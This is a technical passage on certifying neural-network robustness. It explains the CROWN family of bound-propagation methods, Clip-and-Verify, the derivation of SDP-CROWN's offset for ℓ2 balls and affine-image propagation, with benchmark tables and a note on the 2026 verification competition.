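In the two-neuron example, $z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ both have coefficient $-1$ in the margin. CROWN therefore uses the upper sides of both triangles and obtains $z_1+z_2\le3\epsilon$ over the box, which is also the linear program's bound.

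### Branching and clipping

β-CROWN adds branching on the states of unstable neurons. Each case comes with an inequality. If the neuron is inactive, then $a\le0$, and adding $\beta a$ to the margin for any $\beta\ge0$ can only lower it. The bound therefore remains valid, and β-CROWN optimises $\beta$ along with $\alpha$.

The intervals of the other neurons usually stay as they were before the split, because recomputing them for every case takes too long. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) quickly tightens them using the inequalities from the splits. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between $-1$ and $1$, and that the current case makes a neuron with input $2x_1+x_2+1$ inactive. Then $2x_1+x_2\le-1$, and since $x_2\ge-1$, $x_1\le0$. Shrinking the box like this is called "relaxed clipping". For another neuron with input $3x_1+x_2$, the interval shrinks from $[-4,4]$ to $[-4,1]$,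 but the neuron is still unstable.

"Complete clipping" applies the inequality to that neuron directly. For every $\beta\ge0$,

$$3x_1+x_2\ \le\ 3x_1+x_2-\beta\,(2x_1+x_2+1).$$

At $\beta=1.5$ the right-hand side is $-\tfrac12x_2-1.5$, which is at most $-1$, so the neuron is always inactive in this case. The best positive $\beta$ always makes one of the coefficients zero, so the algorithm only has to sort a list of candidates.

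On one competition benchmark, complete clipping reduced the number of cases from 142 million to 5.3 million and the total time from 115 to 84 seconds. On another, it halved the number of cases but took 80% longer than running without clipping, so which of the two versions is better depends on the problem.

Zhou and colleagues also tested their method on convolutional networks that Dathathri and colleagues had used for the semidefinite solver SDP-FO in 2020. The table shows certified accuracy for $\ell_\infty$ balls, with average seconds per certified image in brackets. Clip-and-Verify here includes BICCOS, an extension of β-CROWN that adds linear inequalities known as cutting planes.

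| Network and $\ell_\infty$ radius | Upper limit from attacks | SDP-FO (2020) | β-CROWN | Clip-and-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial, 0.3 | 76.5% | 43.4% | 71.0% (4.3) | 76.0% (6.4) |
| CIFAR-10, smaller, mixed, 2/255 | 53.0% | 39.6% | 42.0% (4.0) | 48.0% (7.5) |
| CIFAR-10, larger, adversarial, 2/255 | 65.0% | 32.8% | 47.0% (8.3) | 51.5% (7.7) |
| The same, trained for 4.4/255 | 63.5% | 46.0% | 55.0% (2.9) | 60.5% (5.6) |

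The two studies used different image samples, but most of the gaps are too large for that to explain. SDP-FO also needed up to three hours per instance. Without branching, the linear program certified far fewer of the CIFAR-10 images than SDP-FO, so for $\ell_\infty$ balls, fast branching has more than made up for the looser bounds.

### Where the $\ell_2$ ball gets lost

With an $\ell_2$ ball, CROWN's last step is still exact because it minimises the final linear function over the true ball. CROWN loses precision earlier, when it replaces each ReLU with linear bounds. These bounds must hold over the neuron's whole interval, whatever values the other neurons take, and together the intervals form a box.

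In an $n$-dimensional ball, one coordinate can reach its limit only if all the others are at the centre. CROWN's linear bounds must also hold at the corners of the box around the ball, where all coordinates reach their limits at once, so they behave as if the attack radius were up to $\sqrt n$ times larger. An $\ell_\infty$ ball is already a box, so this loss doesn't arise at the input, but the convex relaxation barrier still limits how tight the bounds can be.

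Branching helps less as the radius grows, because more neurons become unstable. Splitting a neuron also leaves the rest of the layer bounded by a box.

### Deriving the SDP-CROWN offset

SDP-CROWN takes the slope $g$ from α-CROWN and replaces the offset $h$ with one that only has to be valid over a ball. For one layer, let $x$ be the vector of ReLU inputs, $\hat x$ the centre of the ball and $\rho$ its radius. If $c$ contains the coefficients of the ReLU outputs, the best offset for a given slope is

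$$\min_x\ c^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-g^\top x\qquad\text{subject to}\quad\|x-\hat x\|_2\le\rho .$$

Chiu and colleagues write $x=u-v$, where $u=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is the positive part and $v=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is the negative part. (From here on, $u$ no longer denotes an upper bound.) Both are non-negative and $u_iv_i=0$ for every neuron, which is the description of the ReLU that Brown and colleagues used. The problem becomes

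$$\begin{aligned}\min_{u,v\ge0}\quad&\sum_i(c_i-g_i)u_i+g_iv_i\\ \text{subject to}\quad&\sum_i\big(u_i^2+v_i^2-2\hat x_i(u_i-v_i)\big)\le\rho^2-\|\hat x\|_2^2,\qquad u_iv_i=0 .\end{aligned}$$

The relaxation uses one lifted 3×3 matrix per neuron, whose entries represent the pairwise products of 1, $u_i$ and $v_i$. New variables $U_i$ and $V_i$ replace the squares $u_i^2$ and $v_i^2$, the entry for $u_iv_i$ is 0, and the matrix must be positive semidefinite.

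No product of two different neurons appears, so $n$ of these small matrices replace the single large one. The ball constraint still links the neurons because it limits the sum of all their squares.

In the dual, let $\lambda\ge0$ be the multiplier on the ball constraint, and let $s_i,t_i\ge0$ be the multipliers on $u_i\ge0$ and $v_i\ge0$. A further multiplier $\mu_i$ belongs to the entry 1 in each small matrix. With $B_i=\lambda\hat x_i+g_i$ and $A_i=c_i-B_i$, the dual is

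$$\begin{aligned}\max\quad&-\tfrac12\Big(\lambda(\rho^2-\|\hat x\|_2^2)+\sum_i\mu_i\Big)\\ \text{subject to}\quad&\lambda\mu_i\ge(A_i-s_i)^2,\qquad\lambda\mu_i\ge(B_i-t_i)^2 .\end{aligned}$$

Each $\mu_i$ should be as small as possible. If $A_i$ is positive, setting $s_i=A_i$ makes its square vanish, and if $A_i$ is negative, the best choice is $s_i=0$. The same holds for $B_i$ and $t_i$. The smallest possible $\mu_i$ is therefore $\phi_i^2/\lambda$ with $\phi_i=\min\{A_i,B_i,0\}$, and the offset is

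$$h(g,\lambda)=-\frac12\Big(\lambda\big(\rho^2-\|\hat x\|_2^2\big)+\frac1\lambda\|\phi\|_2^2\Big).$$

Every positive $\lambda$ gives a valid offset. One can check this without the relaxation by adding $\tfrac\lambda2(\|x-\hat x\|_2^2-\rho^2)$ to the original objective. This term is never positive inside the ball, so it cannot raise the objective. A neuron with $x_i\ge0$ then contributes $A_ix_i+\tfrac\lambda2x_i^2$, and one with $x_i<0$ contributes $B_i|x_i|+\tfrac\lambda2x_i^2$. Both expressions are at least $-\phi_i^2/(2\lambda)$, and summing these lower bounds gives the same formula.

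SDP-CROWN needs one extra parameter per layer, whereas a full semidefinite program has about $n^2$ unknowns for a layer of $n$ neurons. It optimizes $\lambda$ and the $\alpha$ values together by gradient ascent, using 300 steps in the experiments.

### A layer with 100 neurons

The formula simplifies when the ball is centred at the origin. Then $\phi_i=\min\{c_i-g_i,g_i,0\}$ no longer depends on $\lambda$, the best $\lambda$ is $\|\phi\|_2/\rho$, and

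$$h=-\rho\,\|\phi\|_2 .$$

For the same slope, the box-based offset is $-\rho\|\phi\|_1$. Chiu and colleagues proved that the new offset is the best possible for this ball and slope. The sum of $n$ absolute values is at most $\sqrt n$ times their Euclidean length, so the offset shrinks by a factor of at most $\sqrt n$. (One passage in their paper calls this the minimum improvement, but if only one $\phi_i$ is nonzero, the two offsets are equal.)

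Suppose we want a lower bound on $-\sum_i\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for 100 inputs in the Euclidean ball of radius 1 around the origin. Each $x_i$ lies between $-1$ and 1, so CROWN uses $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)\le\tfrac12x_i+\tfrac12$. The resulting linear lower bound has slope $-\tfrac12$ in every entry and offset $-50$. Over the ball, $-\tfrac12\sum_ix_i$ can fall to $-\tfrac12\sqrt{100}=-5$, so the total bound is $-55$.

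The new method keeps the slope. Every $\phi_i$ is $-\tfrac12$, so $\|\phi\|_2=5$ and the offset is $-5$ instead of $-50$. The total bound is $-10$, which is exact because the function equals $-10$ when every $x_i$ is 0.1, a point of length 1.

In the two-neuron example with an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\epsilon$, the inputs to the two ReLUs fill a disc of radius $\sqrt2\,\epsilon$. CROWN encloses the disc in a square and obtains $z_1+z_2\le(1+\sqrt2)\epsilon$, while SDP-CROWN gives the exact maximum, $2\epsilon$.

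### Deeper networks

For a deeper network, SDP-CROWN needs a ball containing the inputs of each hidden layer. The ball is centred on the layer's input for the clean image. A ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so the radius is at most $\rho$ times the product of the spectral norms of all weight matrices up to that layer.

The paper instead gives the centre as the product of the weight matrices applied to the clean image, which leaves out the ReLUs. If two layers each have the single weight 1 and the clean input is $-1$, this formula gives $-1$ for the second centre, but the true value is 0. With $\rho=0.1$, the ball would not contain the true value, and the certificate could be invalid. This is probably only an error in the text, which can be checked against the published code.

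Because the balls grow with the product of the norms, they soon become too big to be useful if the norms are large. Chiu and colleagues therefore retrained all their test networks to have a small Lipschitz bound. They trained an ordinary network, then trained a second one to imitate its outputs while a penalty kept the spectral norms down. This lowered accuracy, and the fully connected MNIST network classifies only 79% of clean images correctly.

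### Results for $\ell_2$ balls

The experiments used the first 200 test images and one graphics processor. The table shows certified accuracy for five of the nine networks, with average seconds per image in brackets. "With branching" gives the best result among β-CROWN and two extensions with cutting planes, each limited to 300 seconds. The last column uses only the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

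| Network and $\ell_2$ radius | Correct under PGD | SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN | With branching | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 994 neurons, 1.0 | 54% | 32.5% (2.5) | 1.5% | 41% (173) | 29% |
| MNIST, 48,858 neurons, 0.3 | 84% | 79.5% (88) | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, 5,650 neurons, 24/255 | 47% | 42.5% (10) | 24.5% | 36% (101) | 36.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 15,876 neurons, 24/255 | 59.5% | 49.5% (16) | 0% | 3% (193) | 33% |
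| CIFAR-10, 65,546 neurons, 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5% (73) | 2.5% | 6% (282) | 47.5% |

The neuron counts include inputs and outputs. The largest network has four convolutional and three fully connected layers, with 62,464 ReLUs and about 2.5 million parameters, which makes it far too large for a full semidefinite program. SDP-CROWN certifies 63.5% of images on this network, while α-CROWN and the branching verifiers certify between 2.5% and 6%.

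SDP-CROWN has a smaller lead over the product of norms, a very simple method. The gain ranges from 2.5 to 16.5 percentage points across the nine networks and is at most four on MNIST. Much of the certified accuracy therefore comes from training the networks to have small norms. The radii are also modest. On the largest network, the radius is 8/255, so an attacker who changes all 3,072 colour values equally can alter each by only about 0.14 of a step on an 8-bit scale, if the values run from 0 to 1.

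SDP-CROWN can be compared with a full semidefinite relaxation only on the smallest network. The low-rank solver of Chiu and Zhang solved the full relaxation and certified 53% of images, close to the 54% that withstood PGD, but took 0.3 hours per image. SDP-CROWN was about 430 times faster and certified 32.5%, while LipSDP certified 30.5%. SDP-CROWN's bound is much weaker than the full relaxation's on this network, which conflicts with the paper's claim that it approaches the tightness of slower semidefinite methods. The full relaxation represents products between different neurons and uses much tighter intervals from a linear program. SDP-CROWN does neither and uses only a bound on how far a whole layer can move.

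### Would the formula help for $\ell_\infty$?

Chiu and colleagues tested only $\ell_2$ balls. The formula also covers an $\ell_\infty$ ball if one encloses the $d$-dimensional box in a Euclidean ball of radius $\sqrt d\,\epsilon$. In the two-neuron example, this gives $z_1+z_2\le(1+\sqrt2)\epsilon$, which equals the lifted program's bound and improves on the linear program's $3\epsilon$. For a layer of 500 neurons with 784 inputs and random weights of $\pm1$, it gives a bound of about 23,000 at $\epsilon=1$, while the linear program's bound is at least 196,000.

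These cases are favourable because the weights mix the inputs and the ball rules out many combinations of large activations. If each neuron depends on only one input, the ball touches the corners of the box and the offset does not improve. Trained networks with several layers may lie anywhere between these extremes. A useful method would also have to compete with branching, which is already strong for $\ell_\infty$.

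### Affine-image propagation

A ball fits a layer's inputs poorly when the weights stretch some directions much more than others. For example, two neurons with weights $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(1.5,-0.5)$ turn the unit disc into a tilted ellipse with semi-axes of about 1.62 and 0.62. The enclosing disc has a radius of 1.62, so it is 2.6 times too wide in the narrow direction. An ellipse with horizontal and vertical axes fits better but cannot match the tilt.

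In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the tilted set itself, which they describe as all points $Wx+b$ with $x$ in an ellipsoid. They also optimise the slope $g$ freely instead of taking it from α-CROWN, so the linear bound can adapt to the smaller set.

The tilted set brings back a large matrix condition. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of the ellipsoid's semi-axes, and give each neuron its own multiplier $\lambda_j$. In its simplest form, the condition is

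$$\sigma I-M\succeq0,\qquad M=DW^\top\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)WD,$$

where a larger $\sigma$ makes the bound worse. The best $\sigma$ is the largest eigenvalue of $M$. To avoid computing it at every step, the method uses a limit based on Gershgorin's theorem. For any positive numbers $l_i$, no eigenvalue of $M$ exceeds

$$\max_i\Big(M_{ii}+\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{l_j}{l_i}|M_{ij}|\Big).$$

For the matrix with rows $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$, equal values of $l_i$ give 3, while $l_2/l_1\approx1.62$ gives about 2.62, the largest eigenvalue. The method optimises these scalings along with the other parameters. In a convolutional layer, two inputs interact in $M$ only if some filter window contains both, so most entries of $M$ are zero and the sum is quick to compute.

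The main test used networks trained without a penalty on their Lipschitz constants. The products of their layer norms range from 325 to 1,132, and certificates based on those products prove no robustness. The table shows certified accuracy at the given $\ell_2$ radius. Branching methods had a time limit of 150 seconds per instance.

| Network and $\ell_2$ radius | Correct under PGD | Affine-image, with branching | Affine-image alone | SDP-CROWN | BICCOS |
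|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary, 0.15 | 98% | 86.5% | 69% | 42% | 30.5% |
| MNIST, adversarial, 0.25 | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.5% | 33% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, 8/255 | 75.5% | 61.5% | 51.5% | 34.5% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial, 32/255 | 63.5% | 49% | 39.5% | 9% | 13.5% |
| The same, trained at a larger radius | 53% | 42% | 37.5% | 14.5% | 13.5% |

The version with branching took between 7 and 49 seconds per image on average. Even without branching, the new method certified at least 17 percentage points more of the images than every earlier method in the comparison. In these tests it used the tilted set only for the first hidden layer, where an $\ell_2$ input ball makes the description exact. It did not use the tilted set on the nine retrained networks, since the propagated balls were already nearly tight. Its gain of 2 to 11.5 points on these networks comes from the free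 slope.

The 2026 comparison includes no full semidefinite program, so how the new method compares with one remains open. Its results are also hard to reconcile with an earlier result for the smallest MNIST network. Chiu and colleagues report that PGD leaves 50.5% of images correctly classified at radius 1.0. Their method with branching comes close to that limit, certifying 49.5% in about eight seconds per image. But in 2025 the low-rank solver reportedly certified 53% on the same network at the same radius. A valid certificate rules out every attack, so the 53% and 50.5% figures cannot both be right if the images were also the same.

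The method currently handles only ReLU networks. Chiu and colleagues also derive a version for other norms but have not tested it. For $\ell_\infty$, this version has one multiplier per input coordinate, as the box constraints of the lifted program do.

### The verification competition

General-purpose verifiers still rely mainly on linear bounds. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN won ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT. Its team's description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, lists bound propagation, branch and bound, cutting planes and, for smaller networks, mixed-integer programming, but no semidefinite component. The list is incomplete, since it also omits Clip-and-Verify, which Zhou and colleagues describe as part of the tool. Huan Zhang, the team's faculty adviser, co-authored both SDP-CROWN papers, and the 2026 method runs inside the α,β-CROWN branching framework.

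The competition's time limits make it hard for a full semidefinite program to do well. A benchmark's instances may take at most six hours in total, which leaves 3.6 minutes per image if there are 100 images. The layered program with product constraints took between 55 minutes and three hours per image on MNIST. SDP-CROWN would fit within the limit, but its advantage is in $\ell_2$ balls, and the competition's usual robustness specifications describe boxes. VNN-LIB 2.0, the specification language the organisers introduced in 2026, supports nonlinear operations, so it should be able to express an $\ell_2$ ball directly.
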